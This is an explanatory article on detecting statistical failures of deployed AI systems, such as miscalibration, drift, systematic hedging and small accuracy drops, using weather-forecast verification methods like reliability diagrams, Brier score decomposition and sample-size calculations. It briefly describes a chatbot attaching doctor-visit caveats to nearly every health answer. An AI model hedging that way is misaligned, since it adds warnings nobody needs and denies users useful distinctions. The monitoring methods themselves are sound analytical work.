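# Detecting statistical failures of deployed AI systems when no single output is wrong

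## What an aggregate failure is

An aggregate failure of an AI system is a fault that shows only in the statistics of many outputs, each of which is acceptable alone. Organisations mostly look for faults one output at a time. Software logs record requests that crash or time out, and reviewers read a sample of answers and mark the bad ones. Both methods miss aggregate failures because no single answer is wrong. Detecting one requires a large set of outputs, a record of what was true or normal, and a calculation of how far the two could differ by chance.

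Suppose a question-answering system labels ten answers "80% sure" and six of them turn out to be right. If its 80% labels were perfectly accurate, the system would get eight out of ten right on average, but it would still get six or fewer right about 12% of the time (the binomial probability for ten trials with a success chance of 0.8). We therefore can't tell from these ten answers whether the labels are accurate.

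Suppose the same system gives 1,000 answers at "80% sure" and gets 600 right. If the label were accurate, the system would get 800 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 13, so 600 is almost sixteen standard deviations too low. If the answers are independent, the chance of a result this low under an accurate label is below one in 10^45. The system is clearly overconfident. Yet someone who read all 1,000 answers would find 400 wrong ones, none of which proves the fault on its own, because an 80% label allows for some wrong answers.

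An output is acceptable if a sound system could have produced it, whether or not it is correct. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) argue in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* that a single response is too little to characterise a language model's behaviour. The model composes text by sampling one word fragment at a time, so each response is one draw from a distribution of possible responses.

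### Four kinds

The overconfident system is miscalibrated. A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events or answers prove true, so about 80% of the answers it marks "80% sure" should be right. Weather services call this reliability. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, in the user guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), reports that when the centre's six-day forecasts over one three-month period gave a 90% chance of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, that much rain fell only 60% of the time. No single dry day would have revealed the problem, because a 90% forecast allows for one dry day in ten.

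Drift is a change over time in the distribution of a system's outputs, or in their relation to the truth. A model may start to state higher confidence than it did last month, refuse more requests, or pick up a verbal habit such as ChatGPT's goblins, discussed in a later section. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) traces such changes to users asking different things, changes in the documents a system retrieves, and developer updates to the model or its refusal policy. Xie regards the results more as changes of regime than as isolated errors, so the operator asks whether the system's behavior has changed instead of whether a particular answer is good.

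One simple measure of change is the total variation distance, which Garcia-Lorite and Merino use. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's share of outputs before and after the change. For example, if a chatbot's plain answers fall from 80% to 72% of outputs, its answers with caveats rise from 15% to 21% and its refusals rise from 5% to 7%, the distance is (8 + 6 + 2) / 2 = 8 percentage points. This means that at least eight outputs in every hundred now fall into a different category. The operator may have wanted more refusals, and as Garcia-Lorite and Merino say of such measures, the number does not show whether the change is bad.

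Systematic hedging means expressing more doubt, or making a more cautious forecast, than the evidence warrants. For example, it is sensible to advise someone with a persistent headache to see a doctor. When a chatbot adds this advice to nearly every health answer, each instance is still defensible, but the advice no longer helps people tell serious symptoms from trivial ones. A calibration check misses such hedges because they don't state a probability that can be compared with an outcome.

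The last kind is a small fall in average quality. If a service's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, it gets 130 of every thousand answers wrong instead of 100, and nobody can tell which 30 mistakes are the extra ones. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a similar drop of 3% on one evaluation. It followed an instruction meant to make the company's coding assistant less wordy, which the company had added after weeks of internal testing found no problem.

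A single change can cause several of these failures at once. For example, an update that makes a model slightly less accurate without changing its stated confidence causes drift, lower quality and miscalibration.

### Why error logs and reviewers miss them

An error log records whether a response arrived and how long it took, but in all four kinds of aggregate failure the response can arrive on time and in the right format. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes the problem in general terms: a failure is invisible to a set of measurements if every measurement gives the value it would give for a healthy system. Bajaj separates faults that no available signal could reveal from faults that are detectable in principle but that nobody has set up a measurement for. Many aggregate failures are of the second kind, because the outputs are already stored and only the count is missing (or, for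 calibration, the count and the right answers).

It is hard to say how often failures go unnoticed in this way. Bajaj examined 36 verifiable public incidents and found that 53% were silent, meaning they came to light only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The 53% is not a rate for aggregate failures. Bajaj's leading example is the invented court citations that a New York lawyer took from ChatGPT in 2023, where anyone could have found the fault in a single output by looking up one citation. The collection also includes only incidents that somebody eventually noticed.

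*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes purer cases from deployed systems. A recommendation system kept good scores on its standard accuracy measures while it showed people more and more of the same material. Any one recommendation looked reasonable. The team found the fault after one to two weeks, when it deliberately measured how varied each user's recommendations were. Another system had to make decisions within 100 to 150 milliseconds, and under heavy load it skipped part of its data gathering to meet that limit. Response times and error rates stayed normal while the decisions grew more generic and were occasionally wrong. To see this, the team had to match the moments of slow response with later measures of decision quality, which were kept in a separate monitoring system. These are one practitioner's accounts, so they are better evidence that such failures happen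 than of how common they are.

Reading the outputs fails for another reason. A reviewer compares each answer with some idea of a good one, and the answers pass, or fail about as often as they always did. To notice that wrong answers have gone from 10% to 13%, the reviewer would have to keep an accurate tally over hundreds of cases. In its guide to checking weather forecasts, the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research counts inspection by eye among the oldest and best methods and recommends an occasional look at the raw data, but warns that the method yields no numbers and is prone to subjective bias.

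Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that the same language model can give different responses to the same question depending on the hardware and on which other requests share the batch, even at the setting that should remove all randomness. A worse answer today than yesterday is therefore not enough to show that the model has declined.

### False alarms, power and slices

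A statistical test replaces the reviewer's impression with a rule. Its false alarm rate is how often it reports a fault when there is none, and its power is the chance that it detects a fault of a given size.

The ten-answer example illustrates both. If the operator raises an alarm whenever six or fewer of ten "80% sure" answers are right, a perfectly calibrated system sets it off 12% of the time, which is the false alarm rate. A system that is right only 60% of the time sets it off 62% of the time, which is the power against that fault. Lowering the threshold to five or fewer right answers cuts false alarms to 3%, but it also cuts power to 37%, so the test misses the overconfident system more often than it catches it. Ten answers are too few for any threshold to do well on both counts. A later section works out how many are enough.

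Small faults can be detected in principle. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon compared original language models with versions altered to cut running costs. They held the false alarm rate at the customary 5% and sought as much statistical power as possible. Their method compares the two versions' answers to each question and counts only the questions that exactly one version got right. With it, they could distinguish drops in accuracy as small as 0.3% from noise. However, both versions answered the same questions and the right answers were known, and an operator watching live traffic usually has neither advantage.

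The size of a discrepancy does not show how strong the evidence for it is. In the same three months, when ECMWF forecast a 90% chance of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, that much fell 80% of the time. This is much closer to 90% than the 60% for lighter rain, but ECMWF places very low confidence in the 80% figure because there were so few such forecasts.

A slice is a part of the traffic examined separately, such as one feature, user group or server pool. Even a very large sample can mislead if it combines slices on which the system performs differently. For example, a system might label every answer "80% sure" but be right 90% of the time on three quarters of its traffic and 50% of the time on the rest, say questions in a language it handles poorly. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so its calibration looks perfect, although the label is wrong in both slices. The Joint Working Group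 warns that pooled results can hide differences between weather regimes and lean towards whichever regime supplies the most data. It recommends splitting the sample into more uniform groups, provided that each stays large enough to give reliable results.

That proviso matters because slicing reduces the statistical power in each group and adds tests, which produce more false alarms. An operator who tests twenty healthy slices at a 5% false alarm rate should expect one false alarm on average.

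### Why calibration is not enough

The base rate is how often an event happens overall. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning for a year. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days with that forecast, but they are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella.

A second forecaster in the same town looks at the sky and gives a 70% chance of rain on a third of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at exactly those frequencies. This forecaster is just as well calibrated and the average forecast is still 30%, but the forecasts now separate wet days from dry ones. Verification specialists call this resolution. It measures how much actual frequencies differ between cases given different probabilities, so the forecaster who repeats the base rate has none.

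Suppose that a third forecaster sorts the days exactly as the second one does, but gives a 90% chance of rain to the group of days where it rains 70% of the time and a 30% chance to the group where it rains 10% of the time. This forecaster has poor calibration but the same resolution as the second. Subtracting 20 points from every forecast fixes the calibration. No such correction can help the forecaster who always gives 30%, because those forecasts contain no information about which days are wetter. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that calibration and resolution are independent, and that statistics can in principle always repair calibration but cannot create resolution by adjusting forecasts to match past outcomes.

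The same holds for a language model that is right on 70% of its answers and attaches "70% sure" to every one. It would pass any calibration test on its overall traffic, but its stated confidence would not help a user decide which answers to check. Systematic hedging of this kind is hard to detect because a model that always states its base rate stays calibrated. A monitor needs a measure that also responds to resolution, such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, which the next section explains.

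### Why weather forecasting is the model

Weather services are the natural place to look for methods, because they issue probabilities in great numbers, which helps make aggregate failures measurable. Bickel, Floehr and Kim, in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, cite an earlier analysis of about 169,000 rain probabilities for 42 places in the United States over 14 months.

They also define the event in advance. The National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* defines "rain" as at least 0.01 inch of precipitation at a given point within a stated period of one to twelve hours, so there is little room for dispute afterwards. They can then observe the outcome by checking whether a gauge at that point collected at least that amount.

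Good calibration is attainable under these conditions. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American forecasting programmes that human forecasters can produce reliable probabilities for both precipitation and temperature.

It is unclear how far AI systems meet the three conditions. They produce enough outputs, but many of those outputs carry no stated probability, and it is often harder to establish whether an answer was right than whether it rained. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to list obstacles to monitoring. These include correct answers that arrive late, cost too much to obtain or never arrive, and a lack of agreed baselines for measuring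 change.

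## The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

The Weather Channel is an American cable network and website that publishes a probability of rain for each of the next ten days. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 of these forecasts with rain gauge records. When the same-day forecast was 20%, rain fell only 5.5% of the time.

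The company did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim copied them from the website every day from 2 November 2004 to 16 January 2006. They started with one city in each state and dropped eight whose nearest weather station was too far away, which left 42. Each forecast covered 7 am to 7 pm, and the threshold for rain was again 0.01 inch. Lead times ranged from zero days (the same day) to nine.

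The average same-day forecast gave a 23.2% chance of rain, and rain fell in 18.0% of cases (3,121 out of 17,338). Meteorologists call this tendency to overstate the chance of rain a wet bias. The average is a crude test, because the eight-day forecasts were also 5.2 points too high on average, yet they were worse than no forecast, while the same-day forecasts were useful. Bickel and Kim had to look at each stated probability separately to find the difference.

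### Testing the 20% forecasts

The company forecast a 20% chance of rain that day on 4,930 occasions. If those forecasts had been accurate, rain would have followed about 986 times, but it followed about 270 times.

Bickel and Kim asked how far the observed frequency could stray from the forecast by luck. For N forecasts of probability f, the frequency of rain should fall within this range 99% of the time:

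f ± 2.576 × √( f(1 − f) / N )

The square root is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. A range extending 2.576 standard errors either side of the center of a bell curve leaves out half a percent of the curve at each end. With f = 0.2 and N = 4,930, the standard error is 0.0057 and the range runs from 18.5% to 21.5%. The observed 5.5% lies about 25 standard errors below the forecast.

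The formula assumes that the forecasts are independent, but they are not, because one storm can bring rain to Baltimore, Newark and New York on the same afternoon. In their follow-up study, Bickel and colleagues acknowledged that this dependence would widen the range by an unknown amount. A pessimistic calculation suggests that dependence does not explain the error in the 20% forecasts. If all the 20% forecasts issued on one day count as a single observation, there are about 440 observations, one for each day of the study, and the range is roughly 15% to 25%, still far above 5.5%.

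A mismatch in hours may also weaken the same-day comparison. Bickel and Kim collected the same-day forecasts late in the morning, and in the eastern states they counted only rain that fell after 11 am. If the company's forecast still covered the whole day, the shorter window would explain part of the gap. Next-day forecasts don't have this problem, and in the 2004–06 data the next-day 20% forecasts failed the test too.

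### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots each stated probability on the horizontal axis against how often the event followed on the vertical axis. Forecasts whose points fall on the diagonal are perfectly calibrated. A point below the diagonal means the forecasts were too high, and a point above it means they were too low. If the points form a flat line, the event was equally common whatever the forecast, so the forecasts had no resolution. The diagram should also show how many forecasts each point represents. Bickel and Kim left out any probability that the company had used fewer than 40 times.

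The University of Texas at Austin's *What's the chance of rain?* gives the numbers for such diagrams from the follow-up study, region by region. These are The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts for April to September in 2009 and 2010:

| Forecast | Rain followed, Northeast | Rain followed, California and Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 20% | 11% | 7% |
| 30% | 31% | 28% |
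| 40% | 52% | 42% |
| 50% | 59% | 64% |
| 60% | 73% | 58% |
| 70% | 87% | 84% |
| 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 100% | 96% | too few forecasts |

In the Northeast, the points fall below the diagonal at 10% and 20%, meet it at 30%, and lie above it up to 80%, so the company overstated small chances of rain and understated larger ones. In California and Nevada, rain was less common after a 60% forecast than after a 50% forecast, which is probably noise, since high forecasts are rare in a dry summer. The gap at 20% appears in both regions, though it is smaller than the 5.5% in the earlier same-day data would suggest.

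The 2004–06 diagram for same-day forecasts looked similar at the lower end. Forecasts from 40% to 90% passed the test and could be taken at face value, while those of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 100% failed. A single contrary case is enough to make a forecast of 0% or 100% fail, so Bickel and Kim advise forecasters to avoid both.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score of a set of forecasts is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 on a dry day and 0.64 on a wet one.

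On its own the score is hard to interpret, because a forecaster in a desert can get a good one by always forecasting dry weather. Meteorologists therefore split it up. In the notation of Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, group k contains the nₖ forecasts that gave the probability fₖ, rain followed them with frequency oₖ, and ō is the base rate among all n forecasts. Then

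Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where

- reliability = (1/n) Σ nₖ (fₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = (1/n) Σ nₖ (oₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

The reliability term is a penalty equal to the average squared distance of the points from the diagonal, so a well-calibrated forecaster has a low one. Resolution is subtracted because higher resolution is better. Uncertainty depends only on the weather.

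In the previous section's imaginary town, for example, it rains on 30% of days, so uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for all three forecasters. The last two forecasters in the table give their higher figure on the same third of days. It rains on 70% of those days and 10% of the rest.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0% |
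| 70% or 10% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 38% |
| 90% or 30% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 19% |

The resolution of 0.08 is ⅓ × (0.7 − 0.3)² + ⅔ × (0.1 − 0.3)². The penalty is 0.2² = 0.04 because every forecast in the last row is 20 percentage points too high.

The last column compares each forecaster with one who always states the base rate. Always stating the base rate gives a Brier score equal to the uncertainty, so the skill score is 1 − (Brier score / uncertainty). The skill score is positive if the forecasts beat the base rate and negative if users would have done better relying on the base rate.

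The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts had a Brier score of 0.095 against an uncertainty of 0.148, for a skill score of about 36%. Skill fell steadily with lead time, to 16% at three days and 0.4% at seven, and was negative at eight days (−12%) and nine days (−8%). The difficulty of predicting distant weather can't by itself explain negative skill, because a forecaster who knows only the base rate can score zero by always forecasting it.

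In the same figures, a large calibration error has little effect on the Brier score. The 20% forecasts made up 28% of the same-day total and were off by 14.5 percentage points, so that error accounted for 0.28 × 0.145², or about 0.006, of the 0.095 Brier score. Correcting it completely would have raised the skill score only from 36% to about 40%. An operator who watched only the Brier score could easily miss this fault, which is obvious in the reliability diagram.

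The three-part formula is exact only when all the forecasts in each group have the same value, as they do when a company rounds to the nearest 10%. If a system can state any probability, an analyst might group all its forecasts from 80% to 90%. Stephenson and colleagues show that the formula then needs two more terms to account for the variation inside the groups. In their example, which used forecasts of sea temperature, omitting these terms overstated the Brier score by up to 25% when the groups were few and wide.

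### Why the forecasts leaned towards rain

The best account of the causes comes from Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at The Weather Channel, who described its procedures to Bickel and Kim in December 2007. Computer models produced the first version of each forecast. For the first six days, human forecasters could change the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", but they did not edit the probability. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying weather figures that would fit the new words.

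The program counted any probability up to 29% as dry. Bickel and Kim infer that it treated all the dry values as nearly equivalent and therefore barely favoured an accurate 5% over an inaccurate 20%. This would also explain why the company issued 10% about half as often as 20% in its same-day forecasts. The human forecasters still seem to have helped, since the forecasts they handled were much more skilful than those they left alone.

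The company also rounded its probabilities and adjusted them to fit local rules that tied them to weather descriptions. It used the highest hourly probability as the forecast for the whole twelve hours. The chance of rain at some point in twelve hours is at least as great as the chance in any one of those hours, so this convention can't explain the wet bias. If anything, it would make the forecasts too dry.

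The long-range forecasts had a different fault. Eight days ahead, the company forecast a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Bickel and colleagues later reported that the company deliberately avoided 50% because it believed users would see it as an admission of ignorance. But rain fell in only about a fifth of the forecast periods, so a well-founded 50% would have been a strong warning. Nine days ahead, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time whatever the forecast, so a forecast of 60% was unjustified.

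The wet bias also had a commercial motive. Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, in a passage that a reader copied into the comments on Econlib (2014), describes the bias as deliberate and says the company was willing to admit it. People curse a forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic, but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Silver quotes Rose as conceding that with no bias towards rain "we'd probably be in trouble". ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) gives the same explanation for commercial forecasters in general. ForecastWatch is Eric Floehr's firm; he co-authored the follow-up study and was Silver's source for the comparison.

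Rose's two explanations are compatible, since the software could have produced the bias and the audience's preferences could have left the company with little reason to remove it. Both describe old practice. In June 2025 The Weather Company's *TWCo Widens Lead as World's Most Accurate Forecaster* cited a ForecastWatch comparison of 24 providers that put The Weather Channel first overall for 2021 to 2024. That ranking is based on the number of first places, so it does not show whether it now rains 20% of the time when the channel forecasts a 20% chance.

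There is some case for erring towards rain. The Joint Working Group accepts that deliberately overforecasting a rare event, such as fog at airports, may be justified when a miss has very serious consequences. But the users of a public rain forecast differ in what they have at stake. Suppose one person carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 10%. If the forecast is 20% on days when the true chance is 5.5%, this person carries it every time and needs it about one day in eighteen. Someone who carries an umbrella at any risk above 3% would have taken it anyway. The inflated forecast changes decisions only for people whose threshold lies between 5.5% and 20%, and it makes those decisions worse.

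The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) reports that only about half the population knows what a 20% chance of rain means. Many think that it will rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time. Inflating the number doesn't correct either mistake, so these misreadings don't justify an inaccurate forecast.

### Proper scoring rules

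Forecasters use "hedging" in a narrow sense, to mean stating a probability that differs from their real judgement. Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein's 1967 paper *A Note on Probability Forecasts and "Hedging"* linked the problem to the way forecasts are scored. Murphy later listed "consistency", the match between a forecast and the forecaster's best judgement, as one of three things that make a forecast good.

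A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect a better score by stating something other than his or her real judgement. It is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but states f. With probability p it rains and the score is (1 − f)². Otherwise the score is f². The expected score is therefore

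p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p). The other term, (f − p)², is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so the expected score is lowest when forecasters report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 5% and reports 5% has an expected score of 0.0475. Reporting 20% instead raises it by 0.15², to 0.07.

Other rules that look just as sensible can reward dishonesty. Suppose the score is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring, and lower is better. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% and says so expects a score of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Saying 0% instead lowers the expected score to 0.30. The forecaster gets the best expected score by rounding every belief below 50% down to zero and every belief above 50% up to 100%.

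An audience that resents surprise rain also rewards forecasters for overstating the chance of rain, as an improper scoring rule can. For example, if the Brier score's penalty is multiplied by 4.3 on rainy days, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 5.5% gets the best expected score by stating 20%, which is The Weather Channel's error. However, the same weighting would lead a forecaster who believes 40% to state 74%, and the company's same-day forecasts from 40% upwards were well calibrated. Resentment in this simple form therefore doesn't explain why the bias stopped near 30%, but the software's 29% cutoff does. Users' approval shapes a chatbot's answers in a similar way, as a later section describes.

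Proper scoring removes the incentive to hedge only if the forecaster cares about the score, and a company that depends on its audience may care more about complaints. The score also cannot reveal hedging after the fact, because it compares the forecast with the weather, not with what the forecaster believed. If rain followed 5.5% of the "20%" forecasts, the record would look the same whether the forecaster had deliberately raised the number or made an honest mistake. The Working Group adds that the Brier skill score, unlike the Brier score, is not strictly proper.

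### The follow-up with 13 million forecasts

Bickel and Kim then joined Floehr for a much larger study. From November 2008 to October 2010, they collected 12,805,373 usable forecasts for 734 weather stations. The forecasts came from The Weather Channel, the National Weather Service and CustomWeather, a San Francisco company that sells forecasts to other businesses.

By this time The Weather Channel's wet bias had almost vanished from some of the averages. Its next-day forecasts for April to September averaged 22.5%, and it rained 21.8% of the time. But when it forecast a 20% chance of rain for the next day in those months, it still rained only about 7% to 12% of the time, depending on the region. When it forecast 70% for the next day, it rained 84% of the time. The average looked accurate because low forecasts were too high and mid-range forecasts were too low, and these errors nearly cancelled.

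The Weather Channel's forecasts were also less skilful than the government's free ones. For October to March, the Weather Service's skill scores were 47%, 41% and 33% at one, two and three days ahead, against 42%, 37% and 27% for The Weather Channel. The Weather Service had some advantage in the western states, where its forecasts covered earlier hours and so had a shorter lead time. But it also did better in the Northeast, where the hours matched.

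CustomWeather gave its probabilities to the nearest 1%. Up to six days ahead, this precision was mostly justified, since rain was usually a little more common after a forecast one point higher. From the seventh day on, its forecasts did worse than always forecasting the base rate. Its chief executive told the researchers that the data for those days contained no real probabilities, so the company had derived them from predicted rainfall totals, a method he said needed improvement.

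The Weather Service underestimated the chance of rain, the opposite of The Weather Channel's old bias. Its three-day forecasts for April to September averaged 15.8%, while rain fell 21.9% of the time. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers recorded the forecasts. The Weather Service's web page did not display a 0% chance of rain and generally left out 10% as well, so the researchers recorded every blank as 0%, which they considered reasonable because most users would read a blank that way. An unposted 10% forecast therefore lowered the average even though no forecaster had made an error.

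Each blank that stood for 10% lowered the recorded forecast by ten points, so such blanks would have to make up about 60% of all forecasts to explain the whole six-point gap at three days. That share is implausibly high. For next-day forecasts from October to March, the gap was only 1.7 points, and a 17% share would be enough to explain it. The researchers left out the Weather Service's four-day forecasts entirely because nearly 97% of them were missing in the West.

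In his book, Silver praises the Weather Service as admirably well calibrated, yet most of its forecast values failed the 99% test. Both judgements are defensible. Next-day forecasts of 20% and 30% very nearly matched how often it rained, while those from 40% to 80% were too low, and Bickel and colleagues suggest that adding five percentage points would improve them. With samples this large, even smaller errors fail the test. For 20,000 independent forecasts of 50%, the observed frequency of rain must fall between about 49.1% and 50.9% to pass.

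## How many forecasts a verdict on calibration needs

Bickel and colleagues had almost 13 million forecasts, so they could detect errors of a percentage point or two. People who check forecasts usually have far fewer. A small sample can make a well-calibrated forecaster look badly wrong or a poorly calibrated one look fine.

### Ninety-two rain forecasts for Niamey

*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) compares four methods of forecasting next-day rain in Niamey, Niger, on the 92 days from July to September 2016. One method, ENS, is ECMWF's ensemble of 52 runs of a weather model from slightly different starting points. Its probability of rain is the share of runs with rain. Another method, EMOS, corrects the ENS output statistically.

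EMOS can give any probability, such as 43.7%, so an analyst has to group nearby forecasts into bins before drawing a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the diagram for the same EMOS forecasts with nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins, and the three diagrams were drastically different.

With ten bins, each holds about nine forecasts. If nine forecasts of 50% are perfectly calibrated, the number of wet days will still range from two to seven about 96% of the time, so the observed frequency can fall anywhere from 22% to 78%. Moving a bin's edge shifts a few days into the neighbouring bin, and each wet day among nine adds 11 percentage points to the observed frequency. Giving each bin the same number of forecasts doesn't solve this, because several identical forecasts often sit where an edge should go.

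Dimitriadis and colleagues removed the choice of bins by making one assumption, that rain never becomes less common as the forecast probability rises. Wherever the data break this rule, their method pools the neighbouring groups and gives them their joint frequency. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster uses each of five probabilities on five days:

| Forecast | Wet days out of five | Frequency | After pooling |
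|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 40% | 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 3 | 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 4 | 80% | 80% |

Rain was more common after forecasts of 30% than after forecasts of 40%, so the method merges those ten days into one group, in which four days were wet. If the merged group had been out of order with another neighbour, the method would have merged those two as well. The groups that remain are the bins, and two analysts with the same data will always get the same bins.

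In Niamey, the method pooled all ENS forecasts from 17% to 38% into one group and all those from 40% to 81% into another. It rained 12.5% of the time after forecasts in the first group and 48% of the time after those in the second. On this evidence, rain was no more likely after an ENS forecast of 81% than after one of 40%. The ENS Brier score was 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for always forecasting the base rate. A purely statistical forecast scored 0.206.

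The pooled curve also gives a calibration penalty, which is the amount by which the Brier score would improve if the pooled frequencies replaced the original forecasts. The penalty was 0.066 for ENS and 0.018 for EMOS. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have some penalty in a sample of 92, because the pooled curve fits chance variation in the data, so the EMOS figure alone doesn't show that EMOS was miscalibrated.

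It is usually reasonable to assume that the curve rises, but the assumption can hide a fault. If a system's "90% sure" answers really were right less often than its "80% sure" answers, the fitted curve would be flat where the true curve falls.

### Consistency bars

A reliability diagram needs some indication of how far its points could stray by luck. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed consistency bars for this purpose. In their simplest form, an analyst constructs them as follows:

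1. Keep the forecasts as the forecaster issued them and assume that all of them are accurate.
2. Simulate an outcome for each one, so that a 30% forecast gets rain with probability 0.3.
3. Group the simulated cases exactly as in the real diagram, and record how often it "rained" in each group.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more.
5. For each group, draw a bar that covers the middle 90% of the simulated frequencies.

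A calibrated forecaster would seldom produce a real point outside its bar. The bar runs from 22% to 78% for nine forecasts of 50%, and from about 41% to 59% for ninety. The range that Bickel and Kim calculated for The Weather Channel serves the same purpose when a group contains many forecasts, all equal. Simulation also works for small groups, groups of unequal forecasts and the pooled curve.

The bars lie around the diagonal because the simulation assumes perfect calibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw confidence bands around the estimated curve to show where the true curve could plausibly be.

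One point outside its bar is weak evidence of miscalibration. In a diagram with ten points and 90% bars, a calibrated forecaster has about a 65% chance of at least one such point if the groups are independent.

### The sample size for one stated probability

Consistency bars show what an existing sample can reveal, but an operator planning a check needs to know how large a sample to collect.

Suppose a system labels n answers "80% sure". If the label is accurate, the share of correct answers varies around 80% with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). For a false alarm rate of 5%, the operator raises an alarm when the share is more than 1.96 standard errors above or below 80%.

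Now suppose that the system is really right 70% of the time. The share then varies around 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). For 80% power, four fifths of that distribution must fall below the lower alarm line, so the line has to be 0.84 standard errors above 70%. Both conditions hold when

0.8 − 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n) = 0.7 + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

The solution is n = 137. The lower alarm line is then 73.3%, so the operator raises an alarm if 100 or fewer of the 137 answers are right. For any stated probability f and true frequency p, the formula is

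n = [ ( 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)) ) / (f − p) ]²

| Stated | True | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 36 |
| 80% | 70% | 137 |
| 80% | 75% | about 530 |
| 80% | 78% | about 3,200 |
| 80% | 79% | about 12,700 |
| 20% | 5.5% | 46 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of forecasts needed to detect it. The last row shows The Weather Channel's error, which was so large that 46 forecasts would probably have exposed it. The Niamey sample could not have reliably detected a ten-point error. Even if all 92 forecasts had been 80%, the test would have missed a true frequency of 70% about a third of the time.

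These numbers count only the cases with the stated probability being tested. If a system marks one answer in ten "80% sure", the operator has to collect about 1,370 answers to get 137 marked that way. An operator who tests ten stated probabilities at once also needs a stricter threshold for raising an alarm. Testing each at the 0.5% level keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%, but it raises the number of "80% sure" answers needed from 137 to about 228.

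### Rare events

By the formula, a one-point error takes fewer forecasts to detect when the event is rare. Telling a true 2% from a stated 1% takes roughly 1,000 forecasts, against 12,700 for telling 79% from 80%. But 2% is twice the stated risk and would double an insurer's expected loss. Detecting a doubling takes 36 forecasts at a stated 20%, roughly 1,000 at 1% and roughly 10,000 at 0.1%. In the last two cases, the sample contains about 20 events if the risk has doubled and about 10 if it has not. Information about a rare event comes mainly from the times it happens, so the operator has to wait for enough of them.

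Until then, the record is almost uninformative. If a system forecasts a 1% chance of an event a hundred times and the event never happens, the true risk could be zero, but an accurate 1% forecast would also produce this record 37% of the time.

*Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* (Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, 2008) used formulas and simulated forecasts to study the related problem of establishing that a forecast beats the base rate. For infrequent events, this took a few hundred pairs of forecasts and outcomes. At a 5% base rate, the event would occur in about 15 of 300 forecasts.

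### Average overconfidence and the whole curve

Machine learning researchers usually summarize a reliability diagram in one number, the calibration error. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find each bin's gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps.

Calibration error averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignoring its direction, so chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 answers with confidence near 80%, split into ten bins of twenty. On average, each bin will be off by about seven percentage points, so the calibration error will also be about seven points. With 2,000 answers in ten bins, it would still be a little over two points. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating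 a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times. The standard measure, with 15 bins, systematically gave large errors.

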